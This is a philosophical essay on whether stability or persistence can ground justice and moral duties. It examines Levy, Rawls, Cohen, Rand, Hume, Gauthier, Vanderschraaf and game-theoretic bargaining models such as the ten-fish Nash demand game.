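Levy's other role for stability depends on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has an obligation to do the impossible. Applied to political ideals, the argument runs as follows:

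1. People ought to aim at a form of society only if they could keep it going once they had established it.
2. This form of society would collapse soon after they established it.
3. So it is not the case that they ought to aim at it.

The first premise assumes that a society is a structure that keeps its basic features over time. If people set up an ideal society that quickly collapses, they have really brought about whatever replaces it.

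Levy's main example is a common objection to socialism. Critics say that a modern economy needs incentives to make people productive, and that these incentives undermine the equality and community that socialists want. If this is true, a country that tried to establish socialism would end up with something else. Critics can make this objection while agreeing that equality and community are good. Immanuel Kant used a similar argument against world government in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he wrote that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, until it collapses into anarchy.

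Philosophers have disputed the principle that "ought" implies "can", but Levy says that most of their counterexamples concern individuals, such as people acting under compulsion, and he doubts that these apply to whole societies. A more practical difficulty is that some arrangements are worth having even if they do not last. A truce that lets two armies collect their wounded may break down by nightfall, but the commanders should still agree to it. The constraint therefore applies only to ideals that are meant to last, and how long they must last depends on their purpose.

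Levy compares the constraint to a filter, which can remove options but cannot supply or rank them. Suppose the village in dry country could either share its water equally or let a headman take half, and either custom would last. Both customs pass the filter, so the case for equal shares has to rest on something else, such as the claim that every villager's thirst matters equally. Levy therefore rejects the more ambitious project of the economist Ken Binmore, who tries to derive an egalitarian social contract from stability and efficiency alone.

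Kant's example shows the same limitation. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, agrees with Kant that a world state would be either an oppressive autocracy or constantly troubled by civil wars. The stability filter rules out the state troubled by civil wars, but an autocracy strong enough to hold the world together would pass. The objection to that autocracy is that it oppresses people.

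Thomas Hobbes's argument for authoritarian rule depends on a value judgment, even though only one form of government passes his filter. In Levy's summary, Hobbes thought that any regime except strict authoritarian rule would collapse into a state of nature, a condition without government in which people live in perpetual low-level war. To conclude that people should accept authoritarian rule, he also had to judge that this war is worse than life under a harsh ruler, which depends on the value of life and safety. Levy mentions another reading of Hobbes, on which the state of nature is terrible but stable. Both anarchy and authoritarian rule then pass the filter, so only the judgment about which is worse can decide between them.

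Later history has also counted against Hobbes's factual claim. As Rawls points out, citizens of modern democracies can draw on three centuries of democratic thought and constitutional practice that Hobbes's contemporaries lacked. Anyone who had ruled out democracy on Hobbes's advice would have rejected a workable form of government without weighing its merits.

### Rawls on stability for the right reasons

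Rawls's "stability for the right reasons" depends on people's motives, unlike the stability of behaviour that Levy has in mind. Rawls compared a mere balance of power, which he called a *modus vivendi*, to a treaty between two rival states. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would not be to its advantage, and each is ready to pursue its own aims at the other's expense if conditions change.

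Rawls's historical example is religious toleration. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but toleration would end as soon as one side became dominant. He therefore tests an agreement by asking whether it would survive a shift in power between the groups that support it.

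An agreement can pass this test if each group has moral grounds for supporting it. One citizen may support toleration because of what her religion teaches about faith, and another because he values personal autonomy. A third may have no wider philosophy but think that political values such as liberty and fairness normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls calls this an overlapping consensus. Ferrara's *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* explains that Rawls meant it as an ideal to strive for or a standard for judging existing societies. A society can fall short of it and still be peaceful.

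Rawls may have underestimated how durable self-interest can be. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that parties that lose an election can have a selfish reason to accept the result, because they expect a chance of winning later. A balance of interests might therefore survive many changes of government. It is less likely to survive the kind of shift Rawls had in mind, in which one party becomes confident that it will never lose again.

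Rawls also cared about more than durability. He would object to a regime that lasted because frightened people obeyed whichever group was in power, since he thought that citizens are free and equal and that a democratic regime needs their willing support. Stability does not justify these beliefs.

### Does stability bear on justice itself?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) that Rawls was wrong to use stability to decide what the principles of justice are. Cohen distinguished these principles from what he called rules of regulation, which a society adopts to run its affairs. In choosing rules, we have to consider whether people will follow them, what they cost to enforce and whether they will last. On Cohen's view, none of these considerations determines what justice is. If the fairest division of some good would never last, we may have to adopt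 one that is more stable but still less fair.

The 1833 Act that abolished slavery in most British colonies gave slave owners £20 million in compensation. The people they had enslaved got no money, and most had to work for several more years as unpaid "apprentices". Suppose Parliament would not have passed the Act without these terms, and the owners would have wrecked any law that did not compensate them. Parliament might then have been right to accept the terms. But justice did not require anyone to pay the owners, and the freed people still had a claim to compensation.

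A follower of Rawls can reply that principles of justice are meant to give citizens who disagree about religion and philosophy a shared basis for judging their institutions and defending those judgments to one another. A principle that no society could live by would be useless for this purpose. On this view, whether something is a principle of justice for a group of people depends partly on whether they could uphold it.

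The Rawlsian can also agree with Cohen about the slave owners. For Rawls, the problem of stability was whether people who grew up under just institutions would come to support them. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* points out that he was not asking how to win over people who reject a conception of justice. The owners' threats are not evidence about whether people raised under just institutions would support them, so the threats cannot change what justice requires.

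Rawls and Cohen still disagree about how the limits of human nature affect what justice requires. Suppose that no upbringing could stop parents from favouring their own children, so some children would always have a better start than others. Cohen can call the remaining inequality an injustice that nobody knows how to remove, while a Rawlsian may say that justice for human beings never required removing it. Cohen's description has the advantage of keeping the disadvantaged child's complaint in view. But neither position supports the claim that stability or persistence can ground moral obligations. Rawls defended his principles as fair terms of cooperation between free and equal citizens, and stability was a further condition they had to meet.

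### When resistance causes the instability

The "ought implies can" constraint can be abused. A group that benefits from injustice can resist a reform until it fails, then cite the failure as proof that the reform was never possible.

During Reconstruction, after the American Civil War, black men in the former slave states voted and held office. Armed groups such as the White League in Louisiana attacked voters and officials, and by 1877 the federal government had largely stopped protecting the state governments that depended on black votes. Those governments fell in large part because of this violence, but historians associated with William Dunning of Columbia University later presented Reconstruction as evidence that giving black men the vote had been a mistake.

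A simple calculation shows how the same reform can be stable or unstable depending on who can undo it. Suppose a landowner gets 10 a year under the old rules and 6 under a land reform. Resisting the reform costs him 2 and has a 75 per cent chance of bringing the old rules back. On average, resistance gives him

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 − 2 = 7,

which is better than 6, so he resists. If courts and police protect the reform well enough to cut his chance of success to 25 per cent, resistance gives him

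0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 − 2 = 5,

and he does better to comply. The terms of the reform are the same in both cases.

The landowner can obey the reform but prefers not to. The principle that "ought" implies "can" excuses people only from what they cannot do, so it does not excuse him. But if his tenants cannot overcome his resistance, they are not to blame when the reform fails.

Cohen considers the argument that children should be with their parents, and a kidnapper will not return a child unless the parents pay, so the parents should pay. A friend of the parents could offer this as sensible advice, but the kidnapper cannot decently offer it as a justification, because he is the one refusing to return the child without a ransom. A landowner who calls land reform unrealistic while working to wreck it is in the kidnapper's position.

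One way to detect this abuse is to ask whether the arrangement would collapse even if everyone who could comply did. A rule that villagers give away all their water would collapse even if they were all willing to follow it. Kant's world government, if he was right, would weaken because of its size, even if nobody tried to destroy it. The Reconstruction governments are different, because their opponents could have left them alone.

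Socialism is harder to classify. Critics argue that it could fail even without sabotage, because most people would work less hard if extra effort did not earn them more. In *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), Cohen replied that human nature might not be the main obstacle. He thought we do not yet know which "social technologies", or ways of organising a society, would let socialism work without relying on greed and fear. Levy accepts that critics cannot assume people would have the same motives under socialism as under capitalism. But he adds, as Cohen acknowledged, that socialists need a credible account of the institutions that would replace the old incentives.

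Levy's point also applies to evolutionary models. A model may show that an arrangement is unstable in a population whose members imitate their most successful neighbours. A reformer can reply that people in a better society would be more independent-minded, and a critic of the arrangement then has to show that it would also fail among such people.

A standard of stability can also reward people who have overthrown a just arrangement. *Stability and equilibrium in political liberalism* (Weithman, 2023) describes executives who try to upset the balance of power in their constitutions and establish less democratic equilibria. If a president succeeds and fills the courts and the army with loyal supporters, the new regime may be harder to dislodge than the old one. Citizens who want the old constitution back may have to move slowly, since a failed attempt could get people killed, but their caution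 would not give the president any right to stay in power.

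## When the victims cannot retaliate

Many people who ground moral obligations in persistence believe that self-preservation, properly understood, requires treating others decently. Someone who robs her neighbours can expect them to fight back or stop dealing with her, so she will probably live longer and better if she leaves them alone. This reasoning protects neighbours who can do either.

Suppose Clare manages the money of Tom, who has had a severe mental disability since birth. He inherited the money from his parents and has no living relatives, and nobody checks the accounts. Clare could take most of it without Tom or anyone else noticing. The novelist Ayn Rand and philosophers who treat justice as a bargain both try to derive duties to others from self-interest, and both have trouble explaining why Clare should not take the money.

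### Rand's argument from life to morality

In *The Objectivist Ethics*, Rand (1964) begins by asking why people need values at all. She defines a value as whatever one acts to gain or keep, so values require someone who acts and something at stake. She thinks the fundamental stake is existence or non-existence, which only living things face, since an organism dies if it stops doing what keeps it alive. She asks us to imagine an immortal robot that nothing could damage or change. It would have nothing to gain or lose, so nothing could be good or bad for it.

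Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Things have value only for beings that face the alternative of existing or not existing.
2. Only living things face that alternative.
3. A living thing's natural functions all serve to keep it alive, so its own life is its ultimate value.
4. People should do whatever promotes their own ultimate value.
5. So people should do whatever promotes their own lives.
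6. Human beings survive by using reason.
7. So people should be rational.

This argument condenses a longer reconstruction in the philosopher Michael Huemer's *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*. Huemer adds the fourth step because the conclusion does not follow without it, but he doubts that step and most of the others. A storm cloud has to keep absorbing water to exist, yet nothing is good for a cloud. A bee that stings an animal dies, so not everything an organism does by nature keeps it alive. Natural selection favours behaviour that spreads an organism's genes, so if natural functions determined what is valuable, the ultimate good would be to leave as many copies of one's genes as possible, which Huemer considers absurd.

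The fourth step is the most troublesome because it assumes what Rand set out to prove, ethical egoism, the view that people should always do what best serves their own interests. A reader could accept the first three steps and conclude that everyone should promote everyone's life, since each life is valuable to whoever is living it. Huemer added in a later exchange in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, that the premises about reason do not help. They explain how to survive, which determines what we ought to do only if we already assume that ethics is about serving oneself.

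Rand's morality also applies only to people who choose to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), by Neera Badhwar and Roderick Long, points out that if morality is a means to long-term survival, and choosing death is not immoral, then a suicide bomber does nothing wrong by killing innocent people.

### The prudent predator

Rand held that nobody may initiate force against others, and that people should deal with each other as traders who give value for value. The economist David Friedman has argued that her premises do not support such a strict rule. In what he calls the prudent predator argument, respecting other people's rights is a useful policy but not an absolutely binding one. A prudent predator follows it nearly all the time and breaks it when doing so is safe and profitable.

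Clare can do this. Suppose that she could take £50,000, that the chance of anyone finding out is 1 per cent, and that discovery would be as bad for her as losing £1 million. Her expected loss is £10,000, which leaves an expected gain of £40,000. If she spends the money on medical treatment that adds years to her life, the survival standard requires the theft.

An egoist could dispute the numbers by arguing that people in Clare's position might always underestimate the risk, or that the worry might ruin her health. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians argues that this reply is not enough, because even if murder never in fact served anyone's interests, egoists would still have to say that people should commit murder whenever it did. Huemer makes the same point with an extreme case, arguing that egoism implies you should torture and kill 500 people if doing so would bring you a net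 benefit of ten cents.

Even if no such case ever arises, a theory that forbids the killings only because they would cost the killer more than ten cents misidentifies what is wrong with them.

### A second standard

Rand's main answer is that by "life" she means "man's survival qua man", which is survival as a rational being over a whole lifetime, not merely staying alive. She argues that rational beings live by thinking and productive work, which a thief does not do, even if he lives to ninety and dies peacefully.

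Huemer replies that this introduces a second standard. The argument began from the alternative of existing or not existing, so it could show at most that continuing to exist is valuable. He then asks what makes a life "proper to a rational being". If the test is whether it prolongs one's existence, the new phrase adds nothing, and a hundred years of agony in prison would be better than ninety years of bliss. If the test is whether it suits a rational being, the definition is circular. And if some lives are better for reasons unrelated to survival, survival is not the only standard of value.

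Some of Rand's sympathisers say that she never meant bare survival. The philosopher Douglas Rasmussen called that reading "most implausible" in a 2010 Cato Unbound symposium, because he takes the life in question to be always life as a particular kind of thing. Badhwar and Long also find it more plausible that the goal is happiness in Aristotle's sense, a flourishing life of which virtue is a part. This reading fits Rand's novels, whose heroes risk their lives for the things that make life worth living.

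This reading makes Rand a better moral philosopher, but it means her ethics no longer rests on persistence. If Clare should aim at an honourable life, she has a reason to leave Tom's money alone, but that reason does not come from the fact that organisms die when they stop feeding themselves. Rand would need a separate argument that honesty towards Tom belongs to a good life.

### Does predation harm the predator?

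Rand also argued that predation fails even as a way of surviving. She wrote that looters live only because other people produce what they take. She thought looters could succeed for a moment, but would destroy their victims and themselves in doing so, and she cited "any criminal or any dictatorship" as evidence.

Huemer compares looters to a tribe that lives by hunting buffalo. The tribe depends on the buffalo, but hunting is still a good strategy as long as there are buffalo to hunt. Dictatorships also provide poor evidence that living off others fails, since Stalin died at 74 and Mao at 82, both still in power. Badhwar and Long agree with Rand that nobody would survive for long if most people preyed on each other, but a few predators among many producers can do well.

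In Cato Unbound's *Omitting Practical Wisdom* (2010), Badhwar credits Rand with seeing that predators survive only by free-riding on a more or less moral society. But in Cato Unbound's *Yes, We Can Get Along*, Badhwar concedes that "prudent free-riding is one way of reasoning well as a means to survival". This badly damages the survivalist argument, because Rand wanted to show that reason, as our means of survival, leads to virtue, and a free-rider may be using reason perfectly well to survive. Predators' dependence on producers gives a society reason to keep predators few, but it does not give Clare a reason not to be one.

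Another defence is Rand's view that the interests of rational people, who do not want what they have not earned, do not conflict. *Egoism Explained*, a review in the Objectivist journal *The Objective Standard*, relies on this view of interests as objective to reject the philosopher James Rachels's charge that egoism would endorse theft or rape by anyone who could avoid detection. If Clare's real interests exclude living off Tom, egoism does not require her to rob him.

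The defence works only if there is an independent way to tell which interests are rational. Huemer calls "rational" a fudge word in Rand's theory, because she can apply it to just the conduct she approves of. If rational interests are those that serve one's survival, they can conflict. Suppose two people have the same fatal infection, and one owns the only dose of the cure. The other will die unless he steals it, and he can do so unseen. Rand can call his wish to steal it irrational, but not on the ground that the theft will shorten his life. Badhwar and Long also hold that rational interests can conflict, though they don't think it follows that people's rights conflict.

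The most interesting defence concerns character, and holds that Clare cannot set honesty aside for just one set of accounts. In Rand's account, the virtues are all aspects of rationality, which is a commitment to seeing the facts as they are, and a thief has to hide facts from others and often from herself. She lives in fear of discovery and comes to depend on the people around her not noticing. *Virtue and the Realization of Human Life* (The Objective Standard, 2010) applies this argument to officials who, in the eyes of Rand's followers, live by force. It raises the question of whether these officials, who may seem to be doing well, could live better and happier lives as producers.

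Many people who cheat do end up anxious or lonely, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, human psychology supports such claims only for the most part. Some people forget what they have done or forgive themselves quickly. Doing the right thing can also embitter people, as it does some characters in Rand's own novels. Rand also thought that people are born without values and feel emotions according to the values they later adopt. Huemer objects that if Clare has adopted a predator's values, it is hard to see why she would feel guilty for living up to them.

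Even if robbing Tom really would make Clare miserable, that would not explain what she owes him, as a case from Badhwar and Long shows. If you spitefully step on a man's gouty toes, an egoist must say that you acted wrongly because spite and injustice are bad for you. But the act was unjust only because it hurt him, which is why you should apologise to him and not to yourself. If it had cured his gout, and you had done it for that reason, it would have been a kindness.

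Rand said that every human being is an end in himself and not a means to the ends of others. Tom needs this principle, but Huemer argues that egoism cannot support it. If Tom's life is an end only for Tom, then to Clare it is at most a means. If it is an end for everyone, Clare has a reason to care about it for its own sake, and her own life is no longer her only ultimate value. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2010), Huemer says the straightforward case for rights is that violating them treats a person as a mere means to one's own ends. Rand can make that case only if she gives up egoism.

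### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

The other derivation starts with a group of people instead of a single life. According to theories of mutual advantage, the rules of justice are terms that self-interested people would accept because each does better with them than without them. For example, we each keep off the other's land. Hobbes thought almost everyone had reason to make such a peace with everyone else, because even the weakest person could kill the strongest by plotting or joining with others.

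In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He concluded that "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would not be under "any restraint of justice" towards them. He also thought they could have no property except what we allowed them to keep.

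Gentleness differs considerably from justice. If one of these creatures built a house, and a man took it to store his hay but gave the creature a dry barn to sleep in, he might still have treated the creature gently. The creature could not object that the house belonged to it. In the same way, Clare could take Tom's inheritance as long as she kept him warm and fed. Even this limited protection does not come from mutual advantage. Hume thought that people naturally sympathise with the suffering of others, and he counted humanity as a virtue separate from justice.

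Hume thought that people actually stand in this relation to animals. He also wrote that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and so to throw off justice and even humanity. His wording suggests that the Europeans were mistaken, but on his account of justice, their mistake was to underrate the Indians' ability to resist, and a large enough army would have left the Indians unable to do so. He added that men in many countries kept women in a similar slavery, although women's charms usually won them a share in the rights of society, which would mean that women had those rights only because men found them charming.

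Hume's condition is that the victims are unable to retaliate. The Moriori of 1835 were able to fight but refused. Someone thinking only of his own advantage has no reason to care about this difference, since both kinds of victim are equally safe to rob.

### People who contribute nothing

The philosopher David Gauthier developed the most rigorous modern version of the theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He assumed that rational people try to get as much as they can of what they want, and that cooperation gets them more than acting separately. He argued that they would therefore bargain over how to divide the gains and accept moral rules as part of the deal.

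The hard part is to explain why anyone should keep the deal when cheating pays. Gauthier answered that people can partly see each other's dispositions, and that cooperators will avoid a person they take to be a cheat. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier illustrate the idea. Suppose that cooperators always recognise one another and get 3 points each. They spot a cheat with probability q and refuse to cooperate with him, in which case he gets 1, and otherwise he exploits them and gets 5. His average payoff is

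5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q,

which is less than 3 if q is more than one half. If people are reasonably good judges of character, it pays to be trustworthy.

This improves on Rand's appeal to character, because the penalty for being a cheat does not depend on guilt. But it only gives Clare a reason to be trustworthy towards people who might cooperate with her, and Tom never will. Her business partners may worry, often rightly, that someone who robs the helpless would rob them too. Yet slaveholders could be scrupulous about paying their debts to one another, and if Clare's partners can see that she cheats only people who cannot retaliate, she need not lose anything by how she treats Tom.

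Gauthier accepted the consequence. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He did not exclude old people, because they have earned their care through earlier work.

Self-interest can extend the agreement further. A healthy worker who might have an accident next year has reason to support a scheme that looks after injured workers, because it insures him too. But he has no selfish reason to insure himself against something that can no longer happen to him, and he already knows that he was not born with Tom's disability. Rawls's theory avoids this problem by asking what principles people would choose if they did not know their own talents or place in society. But Rawls hid this knowledge to make the choice fair, and someone who knows he is healthy has no selfish reason to pretend otherwise.

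Affection can also help. Parents who take part in the bargain may insist on protection for a disabled child, and the others may agree to keep the parents' cooperation. This would have covered Tom while his parents were alive, but it makes his claim depend on being loved by someone whose cooperation the others need, and he no longer has anyone like that.

Persistence ethics leads to the same place when it comes to livestock, because its proponents think that groups gain moral standing by demanding it, and a cow cannot strike or bargain. One suggestion is that domestication was itself a kind of bargain struck by evolution, in which animals gave up their freedom for food and protection. Cattle as a species have done very well out of it. There are more than a billion of them, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. But the species does not suffer in a cramped stall, and the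 cow who does suffer there gains nothing from the number of other cows. Clauses in a bargain of this kind also last only as long as they pay the stronger side. (Bargains between groups that both have some power raise separate problems.)

### Buchanan's two kinds of justice

In *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), Allen Buchanan identified the assumption that excludes Tom. On the view he calls justice as reciprocity, only people who can contribute to a cooperative scheme have claims of justice on its members. Some versions, such as Gauthier's, base this on self-interest. Others base it on fairness, since it may seem unfair to take a share of what one did nothing to produce. On a subject-centred view, people have basic claims because of features of their own, such as their needs or their capacity to lead a good life, whether or not they can help or harm anyone else.

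Buchanan also observed that who can contribute depends partly on how a society is organized. In *Everyone Here Spoke Sign Language* (1985), the anthropologist Nora Ellen Groce described Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where hereditary deafness was once unusually common. In some of its villages, hearing people grew up using sign language, and their deaf neighbours worked, married and took part in public life much as everyone else did. In a town where nobody signed, the same people might have contributed far less. A rule that a town owes nothing to people who cannot contribute would then let the town escape its duties to people by organizing itself in a way that keeps them from contributing.

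This argument does not help everyone, since Tom might be unable to contribute under any arrangement. But it does show that justice cannot start from how much a person contributes, because we first need to ask whether the arrangement that limits their contribution is fair.

A follower of Gauthier can object that subject-centred views do not explain why a purely self-interested person would comply. That is true, but it is unclear whether they need to explain this. If Clare asks why she should leave the money alone, one answer is that Tom needs it and it is his. She may not care, and then the courts may have to give her a motive. But her indifference does not show that the answer was wrong, just as a debtor's indifference does not show that he owes nothing.

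### Can a bargain include the vulnerable?

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf argued that critics who say theories of mutual advantage must leave out people like Tom wrongly assume that only contributors can share in the benefits of justice. A rule can be mutually advantageous for the people who keep it going while protecting others. His model depends on repeated dealings, in which people who fail to provide for the vulnerable lose everyone else's help.

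Suppose a village has 100 members who can help others and 20 who cannot. Each season everyone needs help once. Helping someone leaves the helper worse off by 1 unit and the recipient better off by 5. By custom, villagers help anybody in need except an able villager who has wrongly refused to help someone else. The 100 helpers share 120 requests, so each loses an average of 1.2 units a season and receives 5, for a net gain of 3.8. After every season there is a 90 per cent chance that village life will go on for another, so there will be nine more seasons on average.

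An able villager who refuses to help a disabled neighbour saves 1 but loses all future help, an expected loss of 9 × 3.8 = 34.2. Nobody gains by refusing alone, so the custom is a Nash equilibrium. The others will readily punish a refusal, since withholding help spares them the effort of giving it. A 3 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make refusing worse than helping on average, so the villagers do not need to be good at detecting refusals.

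Vanderschraaf's argument therefore refutes the claim that self-interested people could never sustain protection for the vulnerable. However, a thief would still gain from a theft worth more than 34.2 to him, even if he were certain to be discovered, and a villager might gain from abandoning a neighbour who needs very expensive care. The main difficulty is that another custom is also stable. If villagers help only those who can help in return, each able villager gives up 1 a season and receives 5, for a gain of 4. Anyone who helps a disabled neighbour under that custom gives up an extra 1 and gets nothing back.

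Both customs are Nash equilibria, but the able villagers would each be 0.2 a season better off if they all switched together from the inclusive custom to the exclusive one. Mutual advantage among the able thus gives no reason to prefer the custom that protects the 20, and a small reason to abandon it. Because the theory can include non-contributors, Vanderschraaf thought it might include too much, such as embryos and some animals. The main problem may instead be that the theory is compatible with almost any answer about who counts, and so gives no way to determine which is right.

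### Why the powerful sometimes protect the weak

If a bargain could include or exclude the weak, why do actual moral codes so often include them? In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2022) sketches an account in which morality grows out of people's efforts to predict what will make others angry. In his account, groups settle on norms by open or tacit agreement, and powerful people have more say. A society's moral norms are the rules that would describe how its members praise and blame if they corrected simple factual errors and inconsistencies.

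Bostrom acknowledges that this may come close to saying that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. He suggests several ways norms that protect the weak could arise. An elite faction might offer the wider population a deal in order to defeat a rival faction. People with altruistic inclinations might support such norms, or the norms might develop from earlier ones in complicated ways. A rule such as "help anyone in need" might begin because it benefits the group and later apply to outsiders nobody had in mind. People who care about the weak can also help them at their own expense, whether or not the prevailing norms require it.

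These are sensible suggestions about causes, and Bostrom offers them only as possibilities. None of them guarantees anything to a person who is useless to every faction and pitied by no one. He adds that a "higher morality", set by whatever beings dominate the cosmos as a whole, might require some care for the weak. But the weak would still depend on what the strongest prefer.

Bostrom also thinks that even if our society had adopted the norm "might makes right", it may still have been wrong to treat powerless people however we liked. Our word "wrong" might be a rigid designator, a term that keeps referring to the same thing even when we talk about situations in which people would have used it differently. For example, our word "water" refers to H₂O even when we talk about a situation in which people call some other liquid "water". Similarly, people in a might-makes-right society could truly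 say "robbing the weak is permissible" in their language, and robbing the weak could still be wrong in our sense of the word.

This lets us keep condemning the robbers, but it gives the victims very little. The robbers can condemn our conduct just as consistently in their language, and the argument gives them no reason to switch to ours. Bostrom himself asks what depends on it. The argument could also work against the weak in our own society. If "wrong" refers to a pattern in our present norms, and those norms leave someone out even after we have corrected our factual errors and inconsistencies, then what we do to that person is not wrong. A reformer who said otherwise would be mistaken about what the word means, unless the higher morality happened to support her claim.

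### Whether a possible protection is owed

A defender of mutual advantage can reply that some duties depend on convention. For example, people have a real duty to drive on the left, but only where others do so. Perhaps Tom's neighbours likewise owe him help only in the village with the inclusive custom.

The comparison fails because driving on the left and driving on the right are about equally good for everyone. The two village customs differ greatly for the 20 people who cannot help others, because they get what they need under only one of them. Somebody who says that the second village ought to change its custom is making a moral claim, and that claim cannot rest on stability, since both customs are stable. The obvious support for it is that people in the village are going without help, when helping them would leave each of the others 0.2 worse off per season.

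The inclusive equilibrium does show that the change is feasible, which answers anyone who excuses the second village on the principle that "ought" implies "can". But the duty comes from the needs of the people whom the custom leaves out. Bostrom gives a reason of this kind near the end of his draft, where he says that a future without any concern for the weak and vulnerable seems much bleaker than one with some. That judgment is about what would happen to the weak, and it doesn't depend on their having anything to offer in return.

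Even if no custom of helping people like Tom could last, that would excuse people only for failing to establish one. Clare could still leave Tom's money where it is.

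## Unequal bargains that nobody can profitably leave

Levy rejects the economist Ken Binmore's derivation of an egalitarian social contract. A social contract here means the customs and rules that a society actually lives by. Binmore starts from the modest requirement that a social contract must be both stable and efficient to succeed. It is stable if people who pursue their own interests keep to it, which makes it an equilibrium. It is efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

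Many different contracts pass both tests, as *Review of Natural Justice by Ken Binmore* (2024) points out, and a society can choose the fairest. Binmore (2006) argues that the standard of fairness also evolved, as a device for selecting one of the infinitely many efficient equilibria open to our prehuman ancestors. *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) connects the evolution of fairness with food sharing, which insures animals against hunger. If two hunters each catch nothing on half their days, and their luck is independent, sharing reduces the days when each has nothing from one in two to one in four.

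If evolution reliably selects equal terms, a defender of persistence needs little further argument to account for fairness, because the arrangements that last will also be fair. But insurance appeals most to people who run similar risks, and a hunter with a full granary has little reason to join. Game theorists have used a small bargaining game to study when evolution favours equal terms.

### Ten fish

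Suppose two people haul in a net together and find ten fish in it. Each demands 3, 5 or 7 of them. If the demands add up to ten or less, both people get what they asked for. If the demands add up to more than ten, the two quarrel until the fish spoil, and neither gets anything. One person's catch then depends on both demands as follows:

| Your demand | Partner asks for 3 | Partner asks for 5 | Partner asks for 7 |
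|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

This is a simple version of the Nash demand game, which researchers have used to study trade agreements, sharecropping contracts and the division of housework (O'Connor 2022, *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*).

Three pairs of demands are Nash equilibria: 5 and 5, 3 and 7, and 7 and 3. In each case the demands use up the fish exactly, so anyone who asks for more gets nothing and anyone who asks for less gets less. If people could name any number, there would be infinitely many equilibria. *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (Volkov, 2026) explains that ordinary game theory treats the three as equally viable, so it cannot explain why the equal split stands out.

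The philosopher Brian Skyrms took up this problem in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). In his model, members of one large population meet at random, and demands that earn more than the average gain followers. The population can settle in two ways. Everyone may ask for 5, in which case a newcomer who asks for 3 gets 3 and one who asks for 7 gets nothing. Or the population may divide into modest people who ask for 3 and greedy people who ask for 7. If p is the share of modest people, a modest person always gets 3 and a greedy one gets 7p on average. The two do equally well when

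7p = 3, so p = 3/7.

At that point 3/7 of the population ask for 3, 4/7 ask for 7, and everyone averages 3 fish. If the greedy become more common, they meet each other more often, do worse than the modest and lose followers. Someone who asks for 5 succeeds only against the modest and averages about 2.1, so moderation doesn't spread either. (O'Connor's prose makes the modest the majority. That would be true with demands of 4, 5 and 6, but not with these payoffs.)

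The mixed state wastes, on average, four fish in every ten. In 16 of every 49 meetings, two greedy people lose the whole catch, and in another 9, two modest people leave four fish unclaimed.

Skyrms found that the population usually ends up at the equal split. If a third of the population starts with each demand, people who ask for 5 average 3.33 fish, compared with 3 for the modest and 2.33 for the greedy. As the greedy become rarer, asking for 5 fails less often and earns more. It also does better when people tend to meet others who make the same demand, for instance because they deal mainly with neighbours. If people met only their own kind, the greedy would get nothing, the modest 3, and those who ask for 5 would get 5.

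So far the evidence supports Binmore. In a single population, equality is the more efficient of the two stable states and usually the easier one to reach. But a population that began with too many greedy people could get stuck in the mixed state, and the stability of that state would be no reason to stay in it.

### Two accents

Now suppose the people come from the east and west banks of a river and can tell by accent which bank someone is from. They are otherwise alike and do the same work. Each person can make one demand of people from their own bank and another of people from across the river.

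Dealings between the banks now have three stable outcomes: both sides ask for 5, westerners ask for 7 and easterners for 3, or the other way round. Under the convention that favours the west, an easterner who asks for 5 gets nothing, because her partner has asked for 7. A fair-minded westerner who asks for 5 loses two fish without helping anyone, since his partner still asks for 3 and the other two go unclaimed. If a few people on either bank try something different, they do worse than their neighbours, so nobody copies them.

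The convention is also efficient. The two partners always take ten fish between them, as they would under the equal split, and no other division would give the easterner more without giving the westerner less. This is possible because each person can tell from accent which demand to make. In lecture slides, O'Connor (2025) makes the same point about a rule that "blues get more and oranges get less".

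Anyone who judges only by efficiency has to welcome a change from the mixed state to the unequal convention. Suppose people trading across the river start with a mixture of demands on both banks, and everyone averages 3 fish. If the western convention then takes hold, westerners go up to 7 and easterners stay at 3. Nobody is worse off, and far less is wasted.

Stability and efficiency therefore give no reason to prefer the equal split to the unequal one. In Levy's terms, both splits pass the filter. One good reason to prefer the equal split is that both partners did the same work. Another is that a hungry easterner would probably gain more from a fourth and fifth fish than a westerner would lose by giving up his sixth and seventh. But these reasons appeal to fairness and welfare, which a persistence-favouring view was supposed to explain or replace.

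### How an accent comes to matter

The unequal convention can begin by accident, as Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) showed in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*. Each simulated person, or agent, remembers only the demands that recent partners from each group made. The agent assumes that the next partner will behave similarly and makes the demand that would have earned the most against those past demands. Occasionally, an agent makes a random demand instead.

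Suppose an easterner dividing ten fish with a westerner remembers ten earlier westerners, of whom k asked for 7 and the rest for 5. Asking for 3 every time would have got her 30 fish, and asking for 5 would have got her 5(10 − k), so she does better to ask for 3 if five or more of them asked for 7. Once eight of a westerner's last ten partners have asked for 3 and the other two for 5, he asks for 7, because that would have got him 56 fish and asking for 5 only 50. His next partner remembers this demand, which makes her more likely to ask for 3 as well.

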